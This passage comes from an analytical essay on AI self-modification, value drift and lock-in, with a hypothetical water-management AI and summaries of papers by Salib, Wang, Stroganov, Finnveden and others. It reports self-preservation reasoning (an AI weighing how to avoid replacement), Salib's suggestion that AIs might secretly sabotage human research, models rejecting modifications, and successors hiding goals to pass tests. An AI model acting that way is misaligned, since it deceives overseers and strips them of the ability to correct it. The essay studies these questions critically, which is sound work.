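One of their examples is a program that sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. The water AI could sort samples into safe and unsafe this way, based on one sensor reading. With a polynomial of degree 1, its verdict can switch at most once as the reading rises. With degree 2 it can switch twice, and so on. Each time the AI raises the degree, it can fit its past samples at least as well as before, so the change looks like an improvement or at worst harmless. But a polynomial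 of degree 49 can match any set of verdicts, including any the laboratory got wrong, on 50 different readings. A perfect record on those 50 is therefore no evidence that the AI will be right about the next sample.

The standard measure of this flexibility, or capacity, is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of rules can sort in every possible way. An agent has a general guarantee of learning if, for any required accuracy, some number of samples is enough, whatever their source. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the VC dimension of all the rules its self-modifications could ever reach, taken together, is finite. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough, because a long series of simple versions could together cover every possible rule.

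Leaving out constants, an estimate of a rule's error rate from m samples can be off by about √(K/m), where K is the VC dimension. With 1,000 samples and a K of 10, the estimate could be off by about 0.1. If the agent raises K to 1,000 without gathering more samples, the estimate could be off by about 1, which makes it useless.

An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn well despite having far more capacity than would be advisable under this theory. Their proof that an agent will exceed every limit requires a utility function that directly rewards added capacity. Without such a reward, an agent may or may not do so. The theorems also assume that all samples come from one unchanging source, so they do not cover the shifting conditions that make self-modification attractive.

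One proposed safeguard is for an agent to accept a change only if it passes two tests, or "gates". The new rule must make fewer errors than the old one on a separate set of samples, and it must belong to a family of rules whose capacity the designers capped in advance. If each measured error rate could be off by up to ε, the measured improvement must exceed 2ε by at least some margin τ. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ.

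This also limits the number of changes. If the water AI misclassifies 10% of samples, the best rule within the cap misclassifies 4%, and τ is one percentage point, the AI can make at most six changes. The compounding formula gives a much lower total risk for six changes than for a billion. However, the AI must reject any improvement that is too small to measure or needs more capacity than the cap allows.

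The gates work only if the agent can't weaken them. An agent that could edit its own gates would sometimes gain by lowering the standard, so designers would have to make the gates unchangeable or add another gate to protect them. The added gate would need protection too, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem.

These theorems are about the accuracy of predictions. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), by the same three researchers, extends the argument to values. It examines whether an agent remains "teachable", meaning that new human information can still change its decisions in a general way. The simplest example is a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually gives less weight to the corrections. The water AI might do this after noticing that complaints from residents tend to lower its efficiency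 score. Each new complaint would then have less effect, even though the AI never had a goal of resisting correction and could still pass every test of its current behaviour.

The supporting experiment is small. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a simple classifier on artificial data, one up to a fixed amount and the other well beyond it. The extra training hardly changed accuracy (91.7% to 91.5%), but the gap between the loss on new data and on training data grew by about 93%. When both versions then received the same corrections, the longer-trained one improved by 11.8% less. But the improvements were only 0.44 and 0.50 percentage points, and the reported spread around each figure was several times the difference between them. The classifier also did not modify itself. The experiment illustrates how an agent could keep its skill and become harder to correct, but it is weak evidence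 that self-modifying agents do so.

### Drift through reflection

Even an agent that makes no technical mistakes might change its values by thinking about them. Training tends to give an AI many partial aims and habits, and the AI may have to state them for the first time when it designs a successor. Suppose the water AI has picked up an unwritten habit of warning a village downstream before it releases water from a reservoir. If the AI specifies its successor's goal as safe, affordable water for the city, the habit could disappear, even though the AI would have kept it if someone had asked about it.

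Some aims are more likely than others to survive this process. An AI needs computing power and good tools to build a successor, so each generation has a reason to pass on an interest in them. Concern for the villagers doesn't help it build a successor, and each generation may understand that concern a little differently. An AI that noticed the change might stop it or regard it as moral progress. Whether the change counts as value drift depends partly on whether the earlier version would have endorsed it, but that version may no longer be running by then.

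*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) suggests that better planning could trigger such a change. A good planner must be able to abandon a step that isn't working and reconsider the purpose behind it. If a replacement valve doesn't fit, the water AI should ask whether there is another way to restore pressure in that district. A very good planner might ask the same kind of question at every level, including whether to serve the city at all. If an AI behaves well only because it has never examined its highest aims, improving its planning could end that good behaviour.

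They looked for signs of this in two language models from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. In one experiment, the models began solving quadratic equations by a method that could not work and had to switch to another. The researchers interrupted them at intervals to ask whether to switch methods. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, while GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern. This suggests that the more capable model's behaviour was closer to what it would decide on reflection.

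Another experiment tested whether the models would revise their own preferences. It used Dominion, a card game in which players choose cards to add to their decks. The models chose between two cards at a time, and the researchers looked for cycles like the one among Omohundro's three cities. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to do so, while GPT-3.5 sometimes kept it.

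Lucassen and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they examine them, though they call their results "very preliminary". Omohundro would expect any sensible agent to remove a cycle from its preferences. A preference between cards is only a means of winning, so changing it is little evidence of whether a model would give up honesty or concern for people. GPT-4 could also have had fewer cycles because its preferences were already more stable.

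*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, November 2026) tested the argument more directly by letting six language models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, wrote and tested new versions, and decided when to stop. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in all six models' prompts and remained through later revisions. In the longest run, OpenAI's GPT-4o made about 100 changes and kept replacing old wording, but the core values stayed.

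This counts against the idea that repeated reflection quickly wears values away. But Stroganov measured the wording of the prompts, and a model can keep the word "honesty" in its prompt while behaving less honestly. The models also could not change their weights, so every rewrite came from a model with the same training, and that training could restore a value that an earlier rewrite had weakened. A system that altered its own weights would not have this fixed source of correction.

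Over nine runs each, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 adopted 25 new prompts and rejected 71.6% of its drafts, while GPT-4o adopted 243 and rejected 3.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 ended every run by deciding to stop, but GPT-4o did so only once. The number of changes in the compounding formula can therefore depend on the agent's judgement as well as on its designers.

One change may also affect how an agent judges later ones. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that some models trained to describe themselves in particular ways became more likely to reject modifications and to approve of copying themselves, even though a self-description need not contain any goals or preferences. The models only answered hypothetical questions, so this does not show that they would resist a real change. If they did, an apparently harmless edit could make later mistakes harder to undo.

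### Whether errors must accumulate

The compounding formula gives its worst results when every change carries an independent risk, but errors may share a cause. If one checker approves every change and there is a 1% chance that the checker is unsound, that flaw adds 1% to the total risk, whether the agent makes ten changes or a billion. The guarantee Yudkowsky wanted would have to work this way, with a risk of error that does not grow with each use. But an unsound checker could let through many corruptions.

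Repair can matter even more. Suppose each change has a one in a million chance of corrupting the water AI's values, and reviewers find and undo a corruption after another 10,000 changes on average. The chance that the AI's values are corrupted at any moment then levels off at about 1%. Over a long enough run, its values will almost certainly be corrupted at some point, but they will be uncorrupted most of the time. This requires that the reviewers have an uncorrupted standard to compare the AI with, and that the AI still accepts corrections. A teachable agent would accept them, but one whose values had frozen would not.

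The error rate could also fall as the agent becomes more competent. If the first change has a 1% chance of corrupting its values and the risk halves with each later change, the total risk stays below 2% however many changes the agent makes. A slower decline may not be enough. If the risk is 1% for the first change, a half of 1% for the second, a third of 1% for the third and so on, the total reaches about 13% after a million changes and 19% after a billion, and keeps rising towards certainty. Greater competence doesn't undo earlier errors, and an AI that has already drifted may use its competence to protect the wrong values.

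Goertzel made a tentative case in 2020 that drift would eventually slow down. He imagined an AI whose goal includes improving the goal itself, in keeping with the spirit of the current version. The improved goal contains the same instruction, so the AI produces a series of goals, each derived from the last. Small errors could add up along the way, but he sketched a way to measure the distance between such goals and thought it plausible that later goals would be almost identical to one another. He compared them to the stages in drawing a Koch snowflake, a shape made by adding ever smaller triangles to its edges. The first few stages look quite different, but by the hundredth the next change is too small to see.

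If this is right, an AI that has already improved itself many times could continue without much further drift. Goertzel found no similar reassurance for an AI that starts with humanlike goals, and such an AI might change radically before it settles. Yudkowsky also expected the AI to settle, but because it would learn to protect its values. On both accounts the early changes are the most dangerous, but they are also the ones people have the best chance of understanding and reversing.

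## The argument that an AI would decline to improve itself

An AI might recognise these dangers too. If it wants to keep its goals and expects that improving itself might change them, it may prefer to stay as it is. The law professor Peter Salib makes this case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024). He argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, but he doesn't claim that doing so would be difficult.

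The more common view is that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes this position, as Omohundro did. Salib accepts the usual reasons for fearing a very capable AI, which are that greater ability does not bring better goals, that almost any goal gives an AI some reason to acquire resources and protect itself, and that nobody knows how to guarantee that a new AI will have the goals its maker intended. In a podcast, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), he gives Genghis Khan as an example of someone with great ability and bad goals. But he points out that these reasons also apply when the maker is an AI.

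Salib illustrates this with a well-known story in which a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible and it strips the planet for metal. In his version, the paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the steel AI starts to take apart the computers the paperclip AI runs on. The paperclip AI tries to stop it and fails. Salib says his argument works even if an AI has no real fears or desires, as long as it plans for its goals and so acts as if it had such feelings.

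### Why copying an objective does not copy a goal

An AI seems to have one advantage over people in passing on its goals. Human goals are vague, but an AI's designers wrote down its objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training. The AI could give its successor the same formula.

One difficulty is that an AI's objective function may refer to the AI itself. If the function gives an AI credit only for the paperclips it makes, a successor with the same function, even an exact copy of the AI, will get credit only for its own paperclips, and the two will compete for steel. Salib expects most objective functions to be like this, because an AI that scored points whenever anyone made a paperclip would learn very little about making them.

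The AI could avoid this by sharing a single objective function with its successor, so that both contribute to the same score, or by retraining itself instead of building a separate AI. Salib thinks neither would be enough because of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI may come to pursue something that went along with a high score in training instead of the score itself. Natural selection, for example, favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want food and sex, and learning about evolution didn't change that.

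Salib also describes an experiment in which a program earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

In his main example, designers reward an AI for making paperclips, which it does by bending metal, and it comes to value the bending more than the paperclips. It then trains a more capable successor with the same objective function. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, earns a higher score, and comes to value casting. It is an improvement by the original objective function, but the bending AI sees a powerful rival using up metal that it could have bent. Each has a reason to destroy the other, so the bending AI would do better not to build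 its successor.

The bending AI can't easily pass on its goal of bending, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers inside the network. It would first have to find and understand the goal, which is also one of the main unsolved problems for people who want to control AI. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent did not face this problem, since it knew its utility function and could foresee how any rewrite would make it behave. Salib's AI has the same motive for keeping its goals but knows much less about how to do it.

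Salib gives several reasons to expect misgeneralisation in most highly capable AIs. Many different goals earn the same rewards in training, so an AI will probably find a substitute before the intended goal. Substitutes are also often easier to use in planning, just as it is easier to decide what to do in the morning by thinking about breakfast than about the number of one's descendants. And developers tend to discard AIs that pursue the reward itself, because those AIs often cheat.

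The argument requires an AI that knows enough about its goals to worry about losing them, but not enough to pass them on. That is possible, since people are in much the same position. The AI could still test a successor by comparing the successor's choices with its own in thousands of situations, without reading the numbers inside either system. This would reduce the risk, but it could miss a difference that appears only in new conditions. For instance, a test with more chests than keys would not have revealed that the program pursued keys for their own sake.

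### Gans's economic model

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his model, an AI built to make paperclips could gain from more power over resources, but developing that power gives the AI the same control problem that people have with AI. The new capability might take resources away from making paperclips, so under some conditions the AI prevents its development.

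Salib praises the paper but says that it relies on two strong assumptions: that the AI can improve itself only by creating narrower AIs that specialise in accumulating power, and that it can't solve the alignment problem of making an AI pursue the goals its maker wants. Gans writes in *AI and the paperclip problem*, on the economics site VoxEU, that the optimistic result fails if AIs can improve without rewriting themselves, or can solve the control problem with perfect confidence. He thinks the greater danger may be a person who deliberately gives an AI the goal of acquiring power.

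Salib's bending example does not require a specialised power-seeking AI, so it does not rely on the assumption about narrow AIs. He also accepts that an AI might eventually solve alignment, so his conclusion depends on when that happens.

### Three abilities in six possible orders

Salib says that whether an AI chooses to improve itself depends on three abilities: making the improvements, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version with its present goals. An AI could gain these abilities in six different orders.

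| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, in Salib's first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
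| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

To "align" a successor here means to give it the AI's own goals, which may be bad for people. An AI that wants to bend all the world's metal becomes more dangerous if it learns to give a successor that goal.

Salib expects AIs to become able to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, to improve themselves second, and to align the improved version last, because each ability is harder than the one before. To recognise the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable version might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it would need both that understanding and skill at AI research. Alignment is harder still because most ways of making a more capable AI don't give it the intended goals, so an AI would probably find several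 unsafe methods before a safe one. Salib adds that most people can follow the plot of a *Terminator* film, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. In 2024, GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not very good at AI research.

He therefore thinks "recognise, improve, align" is by far the most likely order. In that case AIs would stop at roughly human ability, and people would have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did. He admits he could be wrong, but argues that most of the alternatives would be reassuring for other reasons. For example, if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. The exception is an AI that improves itself before it recognises any danger, and for that case he revises his assessment to "moderate or high".

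That case may be more likely than Salib suggests. A program can search for changes that raise a test score without any awareness of having goals, just as evolution improved organisms without any. Salib says people could build narrow systems like this to improve AI, and he calls them a serious danger, but he doesn't count them as self-improving because they don't plan for goals of their own. That exclusion is reasonable in an argument about what AIs would choose, but it leaves out one way AI could improve quickly. An AI that improved itself for two years before noticing the risk might also pause at a level far above human ability.

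The pause would not affect all AIs equally. If only some AIs care about keeping their goals, the others will improve first. An AI with a simple goal might also find it easier to check that a successor shares it, so it could go ahead while an AI with more complicated, humanlike values was still waiting. But even a simple goal may be hard to find inside a neural network, so simplicity may not help much.

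### Improvements that carry little risk

Salib posted a shorter version of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Several readers, including the computer engineer Wei Dai, objected that an AI could improve itself with little risk to its goals. It could run on faster processors, build a more accurate model of the world, or train narrow AIs as tools. It could also use temporary copies of itself for research and delete them before their goals could diverge. People already improve themselves with practice and medication, and this rarely turns them into very different people.

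Salib, posting there as petersalib, agreed that some changes are safer than others. He suggested that "self-improvement" should mean changes that could plausibly alter an AI's goals in ways it did not plan. He thought the safer changes were less likely to transform an AI's abilities and were not the ones that usually worry people. In the full paper he adds that faster hardware could matter too, because a copy of a human brain running at enormous speed would find ordinary conversation and physical work unbearably slow and might develop different priorities.

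This reply makes the argument easier to defend but less important. If self-improvement includes only changes that endanger an AI's goals, it is not surprising that an AI would be wary of it, and the AI might still become far more capable by other means. Ten safe changes that each made it 20% more capable would together make it about six times as capable. It could also use its new abilities to check bolder changes it could not judge before. Salib's argument would then predict that an AI makes the safest changes first, not that its capabilities plateau.

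Another reader suggested that an AI could change itself in small steps, test each one and restore a backup if its goals had changed. Salib replied that a version with new goals would not want to restore the backup, because it would want to keep its goals just as the old version had. He agreed that an AI might be able to detect the change just before it happened, but doubted that it could do so without understanding its own network.

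The AI could avoid part of this difficulty by leaving the old version in charge and improving a copy. It would isolate the copy and give it more freedom only if it passed the tests. But the copy would be more capable than the AI guarding it, and might pass by hiding its goals. People who test AIs more capable than themselves face the same problem, so Salib's comparison between the two situations is sound here.

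### When waiting costs more than the risk

An AI may improve itself despite some risk to its goals if staying as it is would serve those goals badly enough. One of Salib's readers, for example, would gladly accept experimental brain implants, expecting them to help protect the people and causes the reader cares about.

Suppose the water AI expects to run for another 50 years and, judged by its present goals, now produces 8 units of value a year. A successful improvement would raise this to 10, but one that changed its goals would reduce it to 2. The AI can improve now, with a probability p of changing its goals, or wait T years until it knows how to improve safely. Waiting costs 2 units a year, or 2T in all. Improving now risks losing 8 units a year for 50 years, an expected loss of 400p. The AI should therefore wait only if

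400p > 2T, or p > T/200

If an AI expects to wait ten years for a safe method of improving itself, it should refuse any improvement with more than a 5% chance of changing its goals. If it never expects to find a safe method, it should accept a risk of up to 25%.

These figures assume that the AI's performance stays the same while it waits. In a changing climate, it might lose half a unit of value every year. The ten-year wait would then lose 42.5 units instead of 20, and the AI should accept a risk of up to about 11%. Anything that makes an unchanged agent perform worse over time strengthens the case for the AI to modify itself.

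The AI loses much more by waiting if it expects someone to replace it. Suppose the city plans to install a different model next year, which will produce only 2 units a year by the water AI's standards. If the AI waits, it can expect 8 units in the first year and 98 over the other 49, or 106 in all. If improving itself would prevent the replacement, it can expect 500 − 400p units, which is better unless p is above 98.5%. Salib recognises that developers tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. He treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is also a reason for them not to wait.

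All these values are measured by the AI's own goals. If its designers wanted it to have different goals, a refusal that makes sense for the AI may be bad for the city.

### Whether AIs could hold back together

Even if every AI would prefer that none of them improved, each might improve itself for fear that a rival would. Salib thinks such a race may explain why people continue to develop AI they consider dangerous. American companies, for example, say that if they stopped, Chinese competitors would carry on.

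Whether an AI would decline to improve itself depends largely on what it would gain by improving alone. Suppose two AIs each get 10 units if both hold back and 4 if both improve. If only one improves, it gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Each would then do best to hold back if it thought there was more than a 57% chance that the other would too. If improving alone brought 12 units instead of 7, each would do better by improving whatever the other did, and both would end up with 4. Game theorists call the first case a stag hunt and the second, in which cooperation is harder, a prisoner's dilemma. Salib suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt, though he says cooperation is difficult in both.

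He thinks AIs might cooperate better than people. They could show each other their code, which would make a promise to hold back from improving themselves easier to check. An AI that met an exact copy of itself could predict the copy's choice from its own. Also, only a few AIs might be able to improve themselves at first, and if there were only one, it would have no other AI to coordinate with.

AIs may gain less than it seems from showing each other their code. Salib notes that this works only if the other AI can understand the relevant part. But he expects AIs to hold back from improving themselves because they can't read the goals inside a neural network. If they learned to read a rival's goals well enough to trust it, they might also be able to check a successor's goals, and would have less reason to hold back. They could avoid this problem by running a simple program, separate from the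 network, that blocked any attempt at self-improvement. The other AIs would then have to verify that the network could not get around the program.

People could also keep building more capable AIs themselves. Salib suggests that AIs might stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs to code, damaging hardware or misleading researchers with false results. This could prevent people from creating a superintelligence that destroys them. But the AIs would be secretly overruling human decisions, and they could use the same methods to stop people from correcting the AIs' goals.

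### The forecast of a plateau

Salib predicted from his argument that progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". By human ability he meant being able to do every cognitive task about as well as an average person.

No such plateau had appeared by the end of 2026. This doesn't refute the prediction, because companies, not AIs, decide which models to train. In the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Salib himself said that the leading companies were deliberately building models to help with AI research. The prediction is hard to test because it applies only if AIs gain a real say in their own development, and by then it would be late to find out that he was wrong.

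The order in which he expected abilities to appear is easier to check against events. As he expected, models could explain the risk of misaligned successors before they could do much AI research. They have since become much more useful in research, judging by Anthropic's account of its own engineering work. But they have generally kept helping with that research despite being able to describe the risk.

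A model may be able to explain a danger without having any stable goal that the danger threatens. Rozenshtein suggested that future models would learn the argument from Salib's paper once it was in their training data. Salib answered that a model slightly smarter than people would probably understand the problem, but might also solve it faster than people could. Either way, reading an argument for caution need not make a model cautious, just as people have read many such arguments and continued to build AI.

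Some evidence suggests that models can object to changes to themselves. For example, *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* reports hypothetical refusals. Experiments have also found that some models behave deceptively when they believe people are monitoring or retraining them.

Stroganov's experiment is evidence against Salib's argument, because the models in it readily rewrote their own prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 was selective about its drafts, which might look like the caution Salib predicted, but the wording may have been the only reason. A prompt is also easy to restore, so changing one is much less risky than the retraining Salib has in mind.

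None of these findings involves a model that refused to help build a more capable successor because the successor might not share its goals. A refusal would matter most if developers had no other way to continue. At present they could give the work to another model, do it themselves, or train the model to stop refusing.

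## Whether a civilisation should hold its values still

An AI may be able to decline to build a successor, but a society can't, because its members die and are replaced. Each generation learns its values from the last and passes on a somewhat different set. A society therefore modifies itself whether or not anyone decides it should, and so far it has had no reliable way to stop. Advanced AI might provide one, but researchers disagree about whether this would work and whether it would be desirable.

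### Hanson's view of value drift

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that much of the fear of AI is a fear of the future. He assumes that human cultures can take very different forms, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have very different values from ours even if nobody builds advanced AI, and they will be "unaligned" with us in much the way an AI might be.

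Hanson's readers worry most about a single AI that suddenly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He sees this as close to the ordinary future, with three main differences. First, our descendants are made of metal, which he doubts can matter so much. Second, the change comes faster, which he finds implausible. Third, a single AI is less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of the people it displaces.

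Hanson describes the alternative to drift in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). People who like the world as it is could stop changing, or set up central powers strong enough to control change everywhere and allow only what most people approve. He says this may be worth considering, but he expects fear to block too many changes. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them, and that the public did in effect vote against nuclear energy. A world that stopped AI might then stop the next big change, and each one after that, until progress ended. He also warns that AIs kept as slaves might revolt.

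Hanson does worry about drift, however. In a later post, *Fear Change*, he distinguishes changes in technique from changes in values. A village can test a new way of fishing by counting the catch, but a new norm about family life is harder to test, because the whole community has to adopt it and the result shows only as the community grows or dies out. He thinks activists have changed values over the last few centuries much faster than this kind of selection could remove the mistakes, and he concludes, "Beware value change." One reader replied that each big advance in technology also changes people's priorities, so a society may be unable to speed up technical change while slowing changes in values.

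Hanson complains that cultures are becoming maladaptive, meaning worse at surviving and spreading. This is different from value drift, since a culture could die out while endorsing every change along the way, or flourish with values its founders would have hated.

### Gradual change and sudden replacement

Suppose each generation keeps 95% of its parents' values. After twenty generations, about 36% of the original values are left. An AI that seized control could produce the same result in a day. If only the final values matter, the two cases are equally bad.

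For the people affected, gradual change in values is very different from replacement by AI. With gradual change, each generation knows, teaches and argues with the next, and can reverse some of what it regrets. Nobody has to die for the values to change. A reader of *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* complained that Hanson's comparison gave too little weight to the death of all humans.

This reply is strong against a sudden takeover but weaker against very fast drift. Twenty generations of 25 years each take 500 years. At fifty times the pace, the same change would take ten years. Parents would have little time to teach or object, and Hanson admits that older people could not count on being left in peace. The distinction therefore protects people less as change speeds up, which most AI forecasters expect to happen.

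Biology may also limit how far human values drift. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, suggests that people everywhere share some core principles partly because their brains are similar and evolve slowly. Software lacks this limit, since its goals and structure can change quickly. Hanson expects AIs to think roughly like people because companies will design them for jobs that people do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this inference hasty, because an AI trained to fit into the human economy need not come to value what people value.

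Carlsmith also asks what would follow if Hanson were right about the drift. If future people's values would make the world worthless by present standards, even after full reflection, that is a reason for more control over the future. Such control could leave room for moral progress that people would endorse if they thought it through, without having to fix today's values in detail.

People often object to holding a civilisation's values still by saying they are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make later generations more Greek. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their own values, and beings devoted to causing suffering would be glad of theirs. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't fixed the values of later generations. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments would have changed his mind,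 preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson thinks reasoning had little to do with most past changes in values. If so, the Greeks might have been right, by their own standards, to resist those changes. Carlsmith thinks Hanson may overestimate how horrified the Greeks would be, but he shares some of the discomfort about controlling what future people value. His test is hard to apply in advance because it depends on what people would conclude after hearing arguments that nobody has made yet.

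### How an institution could last for millions of years

People have long tried to make their values permanent with scriptures, constitutions and charters, but the people who enforced these texts died, and their successors read them differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, could prevent this. An institution run by such AIs could probably pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

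An institution meant to hold a civilisation's values still would first need a record of them that leaves less to interpretation than a written text does. It could store a whole mind, either an AI or a detailed emulation of a human brain, and ask it to judge new cases. Digital error correction would keep the copy exact.

Suppose the mind takes up a petabyte, or 8 quadrillion bits, and each bit has a daily chance p of 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping by accident. With a single copy, about 120,000 bits would flip every day. If the institution keeps three copies of each bit and corrects them by majority vote every night, an error gets through only when at least two of the three flip on the same day. The chance of that is about 3p², so about 2 million errors would still get through in a billion years. With five copies, at least three must flip on the same day, and the chance falls to about 10p³.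 The chance of any error in a billion years is then about 1 in 10,000.

This is the same compounding that makes a long series of self-modifications dangerous, but here a little redundancy makes the risk at each step tiny. The calculation assumes that flips are independent, that the voting works and that somebody replaces worn-out hardware. The institution would also need copies in several places, in case of fire or earthquake.

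An exact record of values doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it. The AIs must keep learning in order to do their work, and if their values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be, learning could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting up a fresh copy of the original AI for important decisions. Its values would have had no chance to drift, and the institution would tell it only what it needed to know. To reduce the effect of the briefing, the institution could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer. It could also frequently reset AIs that do routine work to a tested state.

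A vote could cancel random drift. If each of 11 AIs had an independent 10% chance of judging a case wrongly, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

The institution would also have to overcome threats to its power. Earlier regimes have fallen to foreign powers, the deaths of their leaders, rebellions, and technical or social changes that favoured other values. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up a single institution, it would have no foreign rival and its AIs would not age. Loyal AIs could far outnumber everyone else and watch for people trying to build weapons of mass destruction, found a competing power or leave to settle other parts of space. Finnveden and colleagues think the main remaining limits would be alien civilisations, the eventual end of usable resources and disruptive physical events on the scale of the universe.

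Surveillance on this scale is a major drawback of complete control over value change. An institution with poorly chosen and inflexible values could, in their view, be an existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future. But they point out that humane values and liberal democracy may need some of the same stability to survive in the long run. The risk depends largely on what the institution holds fixed. A permanent ban on one kind of weapon leaves nearly everything else open. A permanent requirement to decide things democratically lets values keep changing, but a permanent duty to honour one religion does not.

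Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that such institutions are feasible, and say little about how likely they are. They also assume that people will learn to give AIs the goals they intend. If people fail but keep building more capable AIs anyway, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AIs could end up in charge, so failure would not preserve today's changeable human world.

### Doubts about preserving a society's goals

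Tomasik is much less sure that a complex system can keep its goals. A single AI with a clearly written utility function might manage it, but the future may contain a vast society of interacting AIs, with no utility function for the whole. Like the goals of an economy, that society's "goals" would result from how its parts interacted, and would change as the parts did. A world government could try to impose one utility function on everyone. Tomasik thinks a government of digital minds would find this easier than past totalitarian states did, because it might be able to edit rebellious impulses out of its subjects' code.

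He expects self-improvement to make the problem worse, because AIs would struggle to verify more intelligent successors and rivalry could push them to proceed before checking.

Yet Tomasik also gives a reason to think that values will settle eventually. He compares them to a golf ball that rolls about at random until it falls into a hole. If a society had a 1% chance each century of locking in its values permanently, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years. If each lock-in instead had a 1% chance of ending each century, the society's values would be locked in only about half the time over the long run. Even if goals become permanent, he expects them to drift a long way first, perhaps so far that people today would find the result almost completely alien.

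Even an institution that preserved its goals perfectly could go wrong through bad reasoning. Suppose it has locked in the goal of creating as much happiness as possible, and one of its AIs finds an argument that a new kind of digital mind is twice as happy for the same energy. The argument is wrong, but all the institution's AIs share a flaw that leads them to accept it. They replace every happy mind with one that feels nothing, even though their record of the goal is still exact.

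The safeguards against drift don't help much here. A fresh copy of the original AI has the same flaw, and a vote won't catch a mistake that all the AIs make. The institution could instead lock in one design for a happy mind, but that design might be flawed too, and a bad argument could still mislead the AIs about how to produce more of it.

Finnveden and colleagues mention the extreme precaution of forbidding any reasoning that might lead to drift, even if this ends progress in philosophy. They hope few institutions would choose it. Such a ban would also be hard to write, because a filter would have to detect persuasive errors, and new technology keeps raising philosophical questions about how to use it. An institution that wanted to get things right could do better by repeating its reasoning under many different conditions and having very different minds review it. That makes a shared error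 less likely, but the institution has to stay willing to change its mind, which may be difficult if it was built to resist change.

### Whether competition keeps shaping values

If no single institution dominates, a civilisation's values will also depend on which values help their holders compete. Agents that value hard work and expansion may gain more resources than agents that value leisure. Over time, the values of hard work and expansion would become more common, even if no agent changed its mind.

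A sufficiently capable agent might escape this pressure. It could foresee that leisure now would weaken it later, so it could work as hard as its most ambitious rival and enjoy the leisure once it was secure. Its ultimate values would then not affect how well it competed.

This assumes that the agent can ensure, with little time or effort, that its future versions will still want the leisure. An agent that would accept any successor can skip the checks. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. The careless group grows by 6% a year and the careful group by 5%, because it spends time testing each successor. After 100 years the careful group has 28% of the total, and after 500 years less than 1%. But if checking needs only a single ten-year pause and both groups then grow by 6% a year, the careful group keeps 36% indefinitely. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether keeping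 its values delays an agent's growth once or slows it permanently.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested why preserving values might require little sacrifice. Machines may adopt their owners' values more faithfully than children or employees do, and more of the world's income may come from investments. Someone with 1% of the world's resources could then expect to keep about 1% as the world grew. Tomasik replies that this average can hide large changes. Some people will have invested in Google and others in Pets.com, which failed. Wars, revolutions and taxes also take from particular groups, and a coalition may form to weaken whoever is ahead. Christiano accepted that individual shares could vary a good deal, and did not think his argument very likely to be right.

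In a 2018 post that Tomasik quotes, Hanson accepted that designers might build competitive AIs whose values are stored in a small module, insulated from the rest of the system. He thought that competition and outside influence would still make their values drift. Other AIs could also overtake an AI that the insulation kept from changing its values.

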